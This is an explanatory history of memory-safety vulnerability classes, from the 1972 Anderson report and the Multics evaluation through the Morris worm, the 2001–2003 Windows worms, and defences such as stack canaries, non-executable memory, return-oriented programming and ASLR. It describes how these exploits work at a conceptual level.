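# Why the same kinds of software vulnerability have persisted for fifty years

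## What a vulnerability class is and how memory errors let attackers in

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the system should enforce. It might let a stranger read a customer's records, or run commands on a machine where they have no account. The CVE Program's *Terminology*, a glossary from the international effort to catalogue such flaws, defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

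An exploit is an input or a program that turns a vulnerability into a breach. A vulnerability can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it. Security engineers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. Google's Project Zero team tracks the zero-days that attackers have used against real people. The overwhelming majority are errors in handling memory, according to *Memory safety*, Android's guide for developers.

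Programmers working on unrelated products make the same kinds of mistake, and the vulnerabilities that come from one kind of mistake form a vulnerability class. The best-known class is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer, the memory it has set aside for some data. Security engineers had a written description of buffer overflows by 1972, the Morris worm used one to spread in 1988, and software makers are still fixing hundreds of them in 2026.

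### CVE and CWE

Two public catalogues track these flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE* page. Each record has a number, so that a software maker and a customer can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of kinds of mistake, maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. Version 5.0, from October 28, 2026, contains 956 of them, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). A CVE record with a CWE number identifies both a particular flaw and the kind of flaw it is. MITRE (2025) arranges the weaknesses in four levels, from the abstract to the specific: Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) is a Variant under the Base weakness "out-of-bounds write", which covers writes outside a buffer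 anywhere in memory. In CWE, "Class" refers only to the second level, but security engineers use "vulnerability class" for a kind of weakness at any of the four.

In July 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE had 5,783 entries under *Stack-based Buffer Overflow* and 9,821 under *Use After Free*, a class explained below. These figures count database entries, and one flaw can have several. Counts by class also depend partly on who sorted the entries, because people define the classes differently. According to MITRE's *CWE-121* entry, some people use "buffer overflow" only for writing past the end of a buffer, while others include writing before its beginning, or reading.

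### A 16-byte buffer and a 24-byte input

A running program keeps its instructions and data in memory, which it can address as one long row of numbered bytes. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) describes the layout typical of Unix systems. The machine instructions are at the low addresses. The global variables are above them, followed by the heap, from which the program requests blocks of memory as it runs. The stack is at the high end.

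The stack keeps track of function calls that have not yet finished. Each time one function calls another, the new function gets its own region of the stack, called a frame. The frame contains the function's local variables, including any buffers, and usually the return address, which is the location of the instruction where the program should resume once the function ends. A buffer, whose data may come from anyone, therefore lies a few bytes from the address that controls what the program does next. On a conventional processor, nothing in the bytes themselves marks the buffer as data and the return address as control information.

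A function might read a user's name into a 16-byte buffer without checking that the name fits, as some standard C routines do. On a 64-bit machine an address occupies 8 bytes, and in the simplest layout the return address comes directly after the buffer. If someone sends 24 bytes, the last 8 overwrite the return address.

| Place in the frame | Proper contents | Contents after the copy |
|---|---|---|
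| Bytes 1 to 16 | The user's name | Bytes 1 to 16 of the input |
| Bytes 17 to 24 | The return address | Bytes 17 to 24 of the input |

Nothing visible happens until the function ends, when the processor loads bytes 17 to 24 and jumps to the address they contain. If the input was too long by accident, such as a long surname, the address is meaningless and the program will probably crash. An attacker instead chooses those 8 bytes to control where the processor jumps. MITRE describes two usual destinations: code the attacker has placed in memory, or a useful routine already there, such as the library function that runs system commands. Injected code runs with all the privileges of the vulnerable program.

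Real stack frames can hold other data between a buffer and the return address, so part of writing an exploit is working out the distance between them. In the compiled code that Schreyer prints, another saved value of 8 bytes sits just below the return address. If a 16-byte buffer sat directly below that value, a 24-byte input would overwrite the saved value but not the return address. Overwriting the return address as well would take 32 bytes.

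Even a programmer who checks input can easily make this mistake. In one of MITRE's examples, a function receives an internet address from a user, verifies that it is well formed, looks up the host name registered for it, and copies the name into a 64-byte buffer. The function doesn't check the length of the name, so an attacker can overflow the buffer by supplying an address with a very long registered name.

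An overflow can also cause harm without changing a return address. *SoK* (2018), a survey of tools for detecting low-level errors, gives the example of a record with 7 bytes for a name, followed by a single true-or-false value, "isAdmin". The eighth byte of an overlong name overwrites that value. If the byte isn't zero, the program then treats the user as an administrator, even though it is still running only the instructions its programmers wrote. Defences that guard only return addresses don't prevent this.

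### Memory that has changed hands

A program often cannot determine in advance how much memory it will need, or for how long, so it requests a block from the heap while running and receives a pointer, which is the block's address. The program frees the block when it no longer needs it, and the allocator, the code that manages the heap, may then use the same bytes for the next request. Freeing a block does not erase the pointers to it. Any that remain are called dangling pointers, and a use-after-free occurs when the program uses one to access memory.

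Suppose a chat server keeps a record for each connected user, and one field of the record is the address of a routine to run when the user leaves. When a connection fails, the server frees that user's record, but a list elsewhere in the program still contains a pointer to it. An attacker who is also connected then sends a message the same size as the record, and the allocator puts it in the freed block. Later the server works through its list, follows the old pointer, reads 8 bytes of the message as the address of the routine, and jumps there. The attacker gets the same result as with the 24-byte name, even though every write stayed within its own block.

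MITRE's *CWE-416* entry treats use-after-free as a consequence of some earlier mistake. Two threads may race for the same object, or two parts of a program may each rely on the other to decide when to free it. Error handling is another common source. In one of MITRE's examples, the program frees a block as soon as an error occurs and then passes the same block to the routine that logs the error. Programmers can set a pointer to null immediately after freeing its block, so that in most cases a later use at worst crashes the program. This helps less in programs with complicated data structures, where other copies of the pointer may remain.

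### Reading too far

A program can also read outside a buffer. Such an over-read does not change memory, but it can expose adjacent data to an outsider. A famous case is Heartbleed, a vulnerability found in 2014 in a widely used cryptographic library. According to MITRE's *CWE-125* entry, the software accepted a message whose stated length did not match its contents, relied on that length without checking it, and returned neighbouring memory that could include private cryptographic keys.

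Over-reads also help with other attacks. Operating systems now commonly load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker does not know which 8 bytes to write over the return address. An over-read that leaks a single address can reveal them, and MITRE lists such leaks among the usual consequences of over-reads. Attackers then use two vulnerabilities together, one to learn the memory layout and one to take control.

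### Spatial and temporal errors

*DualGuard* (2026) distinguishes between spatial and temporal memory errors. Overflows and over-reads are spatial errors, in which the program reaches an address outside the object it should be using. Use-after-free is a temporal error, in which the program uses a once-valid address after the memory has been freed. Memory safety is the guarantee that neither kind of error happens, so a program accesses memory only within bounds and while it is allocated. *DualGuard* also counts the use of uninitialised values, meaning memory that the program has not yet filled, as a temporal error, while Schreyer puts it in a separate category.

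A remedy for one kind of error can miss the other. Checking the length of the input against the size of the buffer would have stopped the 24-byte name, but it would not have protected the chat server, where each access fell within the bounds of a valid block. Temporal safety requires disabling old pointers or checking each pointer before the program follows it. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a review of attacks like the "isAdmin" one, concludes that a program with both kinds of safety would be immune to all memory-corruption attacks, since every such attack needs at least one memory error.

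### Three responses to a class

Software makers can respond to a vulnerability class by fixing vulnerabilities one at a time, by adding mitigations, or by eliminating the class. Historically, they have mostly done the first two.

Once someone reports the 24-byte bug, a programmer adds the missing length check and the company ships an update that removes the vulnerability. Users remain exposed until they install it. Companies can speed up repairs by looking for flaws before attackers do, mainly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google (2024) reported that OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software, had helped people find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects by October 2024. But each fix removed a single flaw, and programmers kept writing new code in the same languages. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety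 Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) adds that researchers still find vulnerabilities in code that has undergone extensive fuzzing.

A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. With a stack canary, for example, the compiler places a secret value between the buffer and the return address, and the program checks that value just before the function ends. An input long enough to reach the return address also overwrites the canary, so the program halts instead of jumping to an address the attacker chose. This protects against overflows that nobody has discovered yet, which patching cannot do. The attacker can still make the program stop and can still change any variable that lies before the canary. An attacker who learns the secret value through an over-read can write it back so that the check passes.

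Mitigations also use resources every time the program runs. Google lists slower execution, shorter battery life and higher memory use, and says these effects sometimes prevent deployment. In one of Google's examples, Chrome's developers had kept the code that generates QR codes in a sandbox, an isolated process that limits the harm from a successful attack. With the generator written in a safer language, they could remove the sandbox, and the generator ran 20 times faster.

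Engineers eliminate a class by changing the language, the library or the hardware so that nobody can write that kind of vulnerability. For memory errors, they usually turn to a memory-safe language. Java, Python and Go check the bounds of a buffer as the program runs, and they automatically reclaim a block of memory once the program can no longer reach it. Rust also checks bounds at run time, but its compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the data it points to. A programmer using one of these languages can still forget that names may be longer than 16 bytes, but the program will stop with an error before it writes the seventeenth byte to memory. An overlong name can therefore still crash the program, but an attacker can't use it to take control.

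Elimination also has limits. Rust lets programmers mark passages of code as unsafe, which exempts them from some checks, and mistakes there can reintroduce memory errors. A program written mostly in a safe language may depend on a C library that can still contain such errors. Other classes of vulnerability are unaffected. A Java program, for example, can still run a stranger's text as a database command. Rewriting a large existing system is also expensive enough that few organisations attempt it all at once.

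### The puzzle

In February 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI called buffer overflows "unforgivable defects". They reasoned in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* that effective, well-documented remedies exist, yet many manufacturers still use practices that allow these flaws.

Memory errors are still common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks out-of-bounds writes fifth, use-after-free seventh and out-of-bounds reads eighth. Stack-based buffer overflow, the error in the 24-byte name example, is listed separately at number 14, although it is a kind of out-of-bounds write. Fourteen of the use-after-free vulnerabilities counted in the ranking were also in the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, more than for any other weakness on the list except operating-system command injection. Memory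 errors have accounted for roughly 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in some large products.

The agencies' phrase suggests more certainty than there is about how good the remedy was, and for how long. Automatic memory management and constant checking take processing time and memory, and developers of operating systems and browsers chose C and C++ largely for speed and direct control of the hardware. Google (2025) dates the tools that make memory safety practical on a wide scale, including fast memory-safe languages such as Rust, to the past decade. By that account, manufacturers knew of a remedy for most of the period, but not one they would accept for much of their most exposed software.

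## 1970–1988: the flaw is described, and the Morris worm uses it

Early computers ran one job at a time, so their operators could protect secret data by clearing the machine between jobs. In the 1960s manufacturers began to sell time-sharing systems, which held several users' programs in memory together. Only the operating system (its core was then called the monitor or supervisor) kept those users apart. A mistake in the operating system could expose one user's files to another, or give a user control of the machine.

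The US military wanted to use such computers for classified work. As Ware (1979) recounts in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA set up a task force in October 1967 to recommend safeguards. The task force delivered a confidential report in 1970, which the RAND Corporation reissued for the public in 1979. The task force concluded that security had to be designed into the whole system, including hardware, staff and procedures, and that software safeguards alone would not be enough.

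### The Anderson report

Two years later, an Air Force panel examined in detail how people broke into computer systems. Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the systems on sale gave some protection against accidents but almost none against deliberate attacks by users.

An appendix lists the methods of attack. One operating system gave users a function that copied small amounts of data between their memory and the system's. The function did not properly check the addresses involved, "permitting portions of the monitor to be overlaid by the user". A user could therefore put new instructions into the monitor and take over the machine.

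Security writers often cite this passage as the first description of a buffer overflow, although it only loosely matches one. In the 24-byte example, the program always starts writing at the buffer, whereas in Anderson's case the addresses themselves could be wrong. Both attacks work because a program writes to memory without checking that the destination is permitted.

Anderson also described "scavenging", in which a program asks for a large working space and reads whatever the previous program left there. Erasing the space after each use would prevent this, but designers had mostly omitted that step because it took time, which Anderson reported most users were unwilling to accept. In *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*, Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026) identify scavenging with today's attacks on uninitialised memory and see an early conflict between speed and memory safety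 in the report.

Some products of the time did check array bounds. The panel described an attack on a Honeywell computer whose operators let ordinary users program only in BASIC and a reduced version of FORTRAN. The attackers wanted the processor to run their data as instructions. Writing past the end of an array might have worked, but FORTRAN's supporting software checked array references in the main program, and the operators had removed the features that might have bypassed the check. The attackers then found a kind of jump statement whose destination the compiler did not verify, and used it to jump into an array they had filled with instructions. This let them collect passwords that the operating system had left in memory.

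A contributor to the security blog Shostack + Friends (2008) blamed secrecy for the slow response to overflows, and said that open discussion in the 1990s led to defences against them. Secrecy can explain only part of the delay, since the Air Force cleared Anderson's report for public release.

### Two officers break into Multics

Multics was a time-sharing system conceived in 1965 with security as one of its main goals. The Air Force hoped to use it at the Pentagon, where people with Secret and Top Secret clearances would use it at the same time. Honeywell, which sold Multics, considered it secure enough, so two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, set out to show otherwise. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 evaluation with a retrospective.

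They worked on it part-time, and aimed to find one vulnerability each in the hardware, software and operating procedures. They wrote a program that tested the hardware's protection circuits about once a minute, for 1,100 hours in all. No component failed, but one unusual sequence of instructions let a program read or write memory without the normal permission check. Honeywell told them informally that engineers had introduced the error while modifying the machine at MIT, and had then made the same change at every other site.

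One software attack exploited a gap between checking an address and using it. When a user passed an address to a privileged routine, Multics first followed the address to check that the user was allowed to write there. Karger and Schell constructed an address that led somewhere different each time the machine followed it. It led to the user's own memory during the check, and to protected memory a moment later, when the privileged routine wrote to it.

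Another attack relied on an unfinished repair. The designers had at first guaranteed that a certain register would always point to the user's stack, and wrote supervisor code that depended on this. They later dropped the guarantee because it got in the way of some programming languages. They began searching the supervisor for code that still relied on it, but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that the search was incomplete, looked for such code and found it.

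With these vulnerabilities they could pose as any user, copy the password file and falsify the record of when a file had last changed. They also planted a disarmed trap door (a hidden entry point) in the development system at MIT. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon with the regular software, and nobody discovered it until about a year after the evaluation came out. They estimated that the attacks took no more than 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time.

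Karger and Schell concluded that Multics could not withstand a malicious user, though it was much better than its competitors. They advised the Air Force to use it only where every user had a clearance. They also warned that testers can find vulnerabilities but can't prove that there are none.

### Why Multics had few buffer overflows

None of the attacks in the Multics evaluation overflowed a buffer. In 2002, Karger and Schell reviewed the published history of Multics security problems and found essentially no buffer overflows there either. They attributed this to the system's programming language and hardware.

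The developers wrote most of Multics in PL/I, in which every character string has a maximum length. When a PL/I program copies a string that is too long for its destination, the compiled code cuts off the excess. A C string has no stated maximum. It ends at its first zero byte, and a routine that copies it normally continues to that byte. Karger and Schell thought that C programmers had to work hard to avoid overflows, which were difficult to write in PL/I.

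Three features of the hardware made any remaining overflow less useful to an attacker:

- Multics marked memory that held data as non-executable, so an attacker could not send in instructions as data and then run them.
- It divided memory into segments, and a program that ran off the end of one caused a fault instead of reaching the next.
- Its stack grew towards higher addresses. An overlong input therefore ran into unused stack space, whereas on most later machines it ran towards the function's own return address.

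The count of published overflows is weaker evidence than it looks, because Multics ran at few sites and far fewer people searched it for flaws than later searched Unix or Windows. Karger and Schell had also worked on its development. But their explanation does not depend on the count, because the effect of each feature follows from how the language and the machine worked. They said the features made overflows much less likely, not impossible. The 1974 attacks also show that a system with hardly any overflows can still be easy to break into.

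Karger and Schell judged the systems of 2002 less secure than Multics, and traced this partly to the small computers of the 1970s and 1980s. Designers had assumed that security mattered less on minicomputers and single-user machines, but those machines were later connected to the Internet. Some makers developed more secure versions but sold them as options, and many application developers did not know they existed. Honeywell had shipped its security improvements to every Multics customer, so applications had to work with them.

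Another concern was the size of the 1973 supervisor, which took up about 628 kilobytes and was considered very large at the time. By a rough estimate, the US National Security Agency's security module for Linux took up 1,767 kilobytes with its example policy, not counting Linux itself. Vendors said nobody had built something better because customers would not pay for high security, but customers said no vendor had offered it to them in a mainstream product.

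### The first lists of flaw types

Anderson mentioned that ARPA was paying for studies of commercial operating systems at the University of Southern California and at the Livermore laboratory. Both studies led to early classifications of security flaws. The Livermore project, RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems), published seven categories in 1976. One of them, "incomplete parameter validation", nearly matches the heading under which Anderson had described the overwritten monitor.

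The California project, Protection Analysis, published its final report in 1978. Its researchers wanted to derive general patterns from known flaws so that people without security expertise could search for them in other systems, if possible with automatic tools. Improper validation was also one of their main categories of flaw. Specialists therefore had a name for this kind of mistake ten years before the Morris worm, but most people writing network software did not read these reports.

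### Array checks, and a language without them

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare also brought the case for checking array bounds to a wider audience in his 1980 Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*. He described a compiler his team had written in the early 1960s for the language Algol 60. Programs compiled with it checked every array subscript against both bounds each time it was used. Years later, the team asked customers whether they wanted an option to turn off the checks to gain speed. All of them said no, because they knew how often such errors occurred in real use. Hoare was appalled that language designers in 1980 had still not learned this, and said that such neglect would long have been illegal in other branches of engineering.

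Hoare's customers ran their own calculations, so a wrong answer would have harmed them directly. A company that sells software saves money by leaving out the checks, while much of the harm from an overflow falls on its users. Hoare's story is therefore compatible with Anderson's account of users who would not pay to have memory erased.

By then C was spreading. Dennis Ritchie developed it at Bell Labs in the early 1970s, and he and Ken Thompson used it to rewrite Unix, their operating system. One of their first Unix machines, a PDP-11, had 24 kilobytes of memory, less than a twentieth of what the Multics supervisor alone occupied. The instructions for checking each array access and the space for storing each array's length would have taken up a noticeable part of that memory, and C omitted both. When a C program passes an array to a function, the function receives only the address of the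 first element, with no indication of where the array ends unless the programmer passes the length separately.

C was fast enough to replace assembly language for most of an operating system, and C code was much easier to move between machines. Once Unix was written in C, a group with a new kind of computer could write a C compiler for it and then move most of the system over. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, licensed Unix to universities cheaply and with its source code, and students learned on it. Many early installations served a department or laboratory whose members knew one another. Overlong input there was usually a typing error, so a missing length check was mostly a reliability problem.

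### November 2, 1988

In 1988, strangers could reach many of these machines over the Internet. On the evening of November 2, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) explains how it worked, based on reconstructions of its code. The worm attacked Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running the Berkeley version of Unix, and it had several ways to break in.

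The worm's best-known method was a buffer overflow in fingerd, a small service on many Unix machines that let people elsewhere on the network look up who a user was and whether they were logged in. fingerd read each request with gets(), a standard C routine that copies a line of input into a buffer. The caller gives gets() the buffer's address but not its length, so the routine cannot check whether the line fits. The buffer in fingerd held 512 bytes, and the worm sent 536.

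On a VAX, the excess overwrote the return address, as in the 24-byte example, and sent the processor to a few machine instructions that the worm had placed in the buffer. These instructions opened a command shell that the worm could use over the network. The worm had no equivalent instructions for the Sun, where the same input only crashed fingerd. On Multics, both PL/I's string handling and the non-executable data areas would have obstructed this attack.

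The worm also got in through sendmail, the program that delivered electronic mail. Sendmail had a debugging mode in which a tester could give a list of commands in place of a recipient's address, and sendmail would run them. Many vendors and administrators had left this mode available because sendmail was so hard to configure. The worm turned the mode on and mailed its commands. This mistake is closer to the injection flaws later found in web applications, and it involved no memory errors.

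The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept them in scrambled form in a file that every user could read, so the worm could scramble its guesses and compare the results without any failed logins. For each account it tried an empty password, the user's own names and simple variations on them, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the system's online dictionary. Some sites said it found more than half of their passwords.

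The last weakness, trust between machines, made passwords useful. Users could list other computers from which they wanted to log in without a password, and those computers often allowed the same in return. The worm read these lists and tried to get into each machine named there. It also tried stolen passwords on other machines, since people often used the same one everywhere.

Once it had a way into a machine, the worm sent a 99-line C program, which the machine compiled and ran. This program connected back to the attacking machine, fetched Sun and VAX versions of the full worm, and started whichever one worked. The new copy deleted its files from the disk, kept running in memory and looked for more targets.

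The worm's copies did little deliberate damage, but there were too many of them. Each was supposed to check for others on the same machine so that extras would shut down. One in seven skipped this check and ran indefinitely, and the rest spent a good while guessing passwords before any extras stopped. Copies accumulated on machines until the machines could do nothing else.

Spafford's later account, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, reconstructs the defence almost hour by hour. Programmers at Berkeley had a provisional repair for sendmail by five the next morning. That afternoon, staff at Purdue University found that machines with the repair had been reinfected through fingerd, which was still vulnerable. A programmer at Berkeley had worked out the fingerd attack that morning, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than 12 hours. A friend of Morris had posted an anonymous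 warning with instructions during the night, but it took well over a day to spread because the network was overloaded and many sites had disconnected for safety.

### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

The usual figure of about 6,000 infected computers is an estimate, because nobody counted them. A few weeks before the worm, at a meeting of Internet engineers, Mark Lottor had put the size of the network at about 60,000 computers, and 6,000 is a tenth of that. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that he was present when the 6,000 figure was produced, and that someone had guessed both the size of the network and the ten percent. Administrators could hardly check the number afterwards, because restarting a machine removed the worm and most signs of it. Spafford's range of 3,000 to 6,000 is safer, but it also rests on estimates.

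### What changed, and what stayed in the C standard

The worm showed that administrators had no reliable way to warn one another. Before the end of 1988, the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Sites could report attacks to CERT, which sent out warnings and news of fixes. Morris was convicted of a federal crime in January 1990 and received probation, community service and a fine.

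Officials and researchers argued again about secrecy. Participants at a meeting on November 8 agreed not to release the reconstructed code to the public, to avoid helping imitators. Spafford thought this could only delay them. By December 8 he knew of at least eleven reconstructions, and he believed software makers needed the details to find similar holes in their own products.

Repairing fingerd was easy because C already had fgets(), which does the same job as gets() but also takes the buffer's length. The Berkeley group searched its system's servers for gets() and found it in only two. Getting rid of gets() everywhere was harder. Spafford wrote within weeks of the attack that experienced C programmers knew the routine was dangerous and used it anyway, and that the coming American standard for C was about to make it an official part of the language.

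The C standard published in 1989 included gets(). The committee's task was largely to document existing practice so that existing programs would keep working, and many of those programs called gets(). Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford counted the resulting overflow vulnerabilities in the hundreds, and new worms were using them. The international committee declared gets() obsolescent in 2007 and removed it from the 2011 standard, 23 years after the worm.

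The removal affected one routine. The C standard still includes strcpy() and sprintf(), which Spafford listed in 1988 among the routines that can overrun a buffer. Laramore and colleagues consider bounded replacements such as fgets() helpful but far from enough to make C memory-safe, since programmers can still misuse pointers in many other ways.

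## 1989–2014: defences against exploitation and how attackers answered them

In the early 1990s few public texts explained how to turn a buffer overflow into a working attack. In November 1996 the online hacker magazine *Phrack* published a full lesson by Elias Levy, who wrote as Aleph One and moderated Bugtraq, a mailing list for newly found vulnerabilities. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* described how C programs lay out the stack, how an overlong input reaches the return address, and how to write the machine instructions that the new address should lead to. Programmers call these instructions shellcode because they usually open a command shell. The article also showed how to avoid zero bytes, which shellcode normally can't contain because they end a C string. Anyone who knew C could now repeat the method on other programs with the same mistake.

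### Code Red, Slammer and Blaster

Between 2001 and 2003 three worms spread through buffer overflows in Microsoft products. Microsoft had released a patch before each of them appeared.

| Worm | Flaw made public | Main outbreak | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 18, 2001 | July 19, 2001 | More than 359,000 in under 14 hours |
| Slammer | July 2002 | January 25, 2003 | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes |
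| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | More than 100,000 in a week |

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server. According to *Code-Red Worms*, by the Internet measurement centre CAIDA, the first version spread slowly because every copy started its random number generator from the same value and so tried the same list of addresses. A week later a version with varying starting values appeared, and at its peak it infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but many were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) estimated that the epidemic, including later strains, cost more than $2.6 billion.

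Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet, so an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies. It contained nothing destructive, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Administrators began to filter that traffic only after the worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine.

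Blaster's author needed less skill because a researcher had posted a working exploit ten days after Microsoft announced the flaw, and the author copied code from it. Counts of infected computers differ widely. Monitors on an unused part of the Internet recorded about 106,000 infected addresses in a day, whereas Microsoft reported that its removal tool had helped to clean 8 million computers in January 2004. Infected machines were still scanning for others to infect a year after the outbreak.

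### Microsoft's memo and the Security Development Lifecycle

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, wrote to all employees about security on January 15, 2002, between Code Red and Slammer. He told them that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register, a technology news site that reprinted the memo, was scornful. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook mail program as a model, but the site thought Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation. Microsoft did commit staff to the effort. A USENIX conference slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, cites a New York Times report that 7,000 Microsoft programmers would stop development for February 2002 to take security training.

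This work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks for each stage of a product's development. Senior management approved it in about 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. As Lipner and Howard (2005) describe the process in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, designers work out how someone might attack the product, programmers run tools that scan the source code for known mistakes, and teams review the code and test its security. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), other product teams complained at first that the process was too centred on Windows, and the company adapted it so that requirements could vary between products.

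Microsoft issued 9 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. Michael Howard, who helped to create the process, told Microsoft's press office that vulnerabilities with those ratings had fallen by 63 percent in the first year. The two figures differ partly because one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. Both depend on Microsoft's own severity ratings, and Windows Server 2003 also came with many services switched off, so the fall doesn't prove that programmers were making fewer mistakes.

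Howard wrote in *Trustworthy Computing* that developers will never eliminate all vulnerabilities, one of the lessons he listed from the first five years. Microsoft and others therefore also built mitigations for the flaws that remained.

### Stack canaries

In 1998, Crispin Cowan and colleagues introduced canaries, secret values that guard return addresses, in a C compiler extension called StackGuard. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of memory attacks and defences, put the average slowdown from canaries at less than 1 percent. Canaries also worked with existing programs and libraries, and compiler makers adopted them widely.

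A canary detects an attack only if the attack overwrites it. If a program lets an attacker choose which position in an array to write to, the attacker can overwrite the return address directly and leave the canary untouched. Attackers could also overwrite function pointers, the addresses of routines that the program will call later. Many of these are on the heap, where a stack canary has no effect. ProPolice, a later canary system, rearranged each stack frame so that an overflowing buffer was less likely to reach other variables before it reached the canary.

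The Blaster worm exploited a flaw that Windows Server 2003 shared with older versions of Windows. Because Microsoft had compiled Server 2003 with canaries, the worm's input crashed the vulnerable service there without infecting the machine.

### Non-executable memory and the reuse of existing code

Aleph One's method delivers the attacker's instructions as data. Multics had marked data as non-executable in the 1970s, and in 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer released a Linux patch that did the same for the stack. The PaX project, which developed security patches for Linux, extended this protection to all memory, so that a program could write to a page or run instructions from it, but not both. This slowed programs considerably on processors that couldn't mark individual pages as non-executable. AMD and Intel then added that feature, which removed almost all of the slowdown, and Microsoft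 began to use it in an update to Windows XP in 2004.

The processor checks only whether the memory it is about to run is executable, not how the program came to jump there. Solar Designer had also been the first to suggest a way round the defence, which was to point the return address at a routine already in memory. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, so security researchers called this attack return-into-libc.

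Defenders still thought non-executable memory was worthwhile, because return-into-libc attacks seemed limited. An attacker could call one library function after another but seemed unable to write loops or branches, and the library's maintainers could remove the most useful functions. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that attackers could write loops and branches, and that removing functions would not stop them.

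Shacham's attack runs fragments of existing code without calling any functions. Each fragment is two or three instructions long and ends in a return instruction, which makes the processor take the next address from the stack and jump to it. An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with a list of the fragments' addresses, and the processor runs them one after another. Some fragments load or add numbers. Others change the processor's place in the list, which allows loops and branches. Shacham called the technique return-oriented programming and showed that the fragments in one version of libc were enough for any computation.

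Many of the fragments began partway through an instruction that the compiler had generated. Intel's x86 instructions vary in length and can begin at any byte, so a processor that starts reading one byte late finds different instructions, which are often valid. Shacham compared this to English printed without spaces, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address". His program searched libc for the byte that encodes a return, worked backwards from each occurrence, and found thousands of usable sequences.

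Fixed-length instructions would remove these accidental fragments but not the ones a compiler produces on purpose. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues described working attacks on both x86 and SPARC, a processor design with fixed-length instructions, in *Return-Oriented Programming* (2012). Some defenders proposed watching for suspicious returns, but Checkoway, Davi and colleagues evaded such monitoring in *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns* (2010) by using other instruction sequences that behave like a return.

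### Guessing a random address

An attacker who wants to reuse code must know where it is in memory. In 2001 PaX introduced address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses each time it starts. An exploit that uses the wrong address will probably crash the program. ASLR relies on this and does not check anything as the program runs.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues measured how long it would take to guess a randomized address on a 32-bit machine. ASLR could not easily change the lowest 12 bits of an address, which give the position within a page of memory. PaX also kept the top 4 bits fixed so that programs could still request large blocks of memory. That left 16 bits for the location of libc, or 65,536 possible positions.

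The experiment used an Apache web server with an added vulnerable 64-byte buffer, modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle product. Each request contained a guess at the address of a libc function that makes a program pause. If the guess was wrong, the process crashed and Apache started another with the same memory layout. The attacker learned where libc was when a correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810.

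While the layout stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each failed guess, and the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. With *n* bits of randomness, the average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ) / 2ⁿ = (2ⁿ + 1) / 2

which is about 32,768 for 16 bits. If the system chooses a new layout after every crash, the attacker cannot rule anything out. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the average is 2ⁿ. Changing the layout constantly therefore only doubles the work, the same gain as one more random bit.

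An average of 32,768 guesses in 216 seconds is about 152 guesses per second. The times below assume that rate and a fixed layout.

| Random bits | Possible positions | Average guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 216 seconds |
| 28 | 268,435,456 | about 134 million | about 10 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 550 billion | about 115 years |

The 12-bit difference between the first two rows multiplies the time by 4,096. Shacham and colleagues considered guessing infeasible at 28 bits. An attacker could wait ten days, but would have to send about 27 gigabytes, at roughly 200 bytes per guess, and crash the server's processes more than 130 million times, which an administrator would probably notice. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to offer at least 40 random bits and considered moving to them the most promising remedy.

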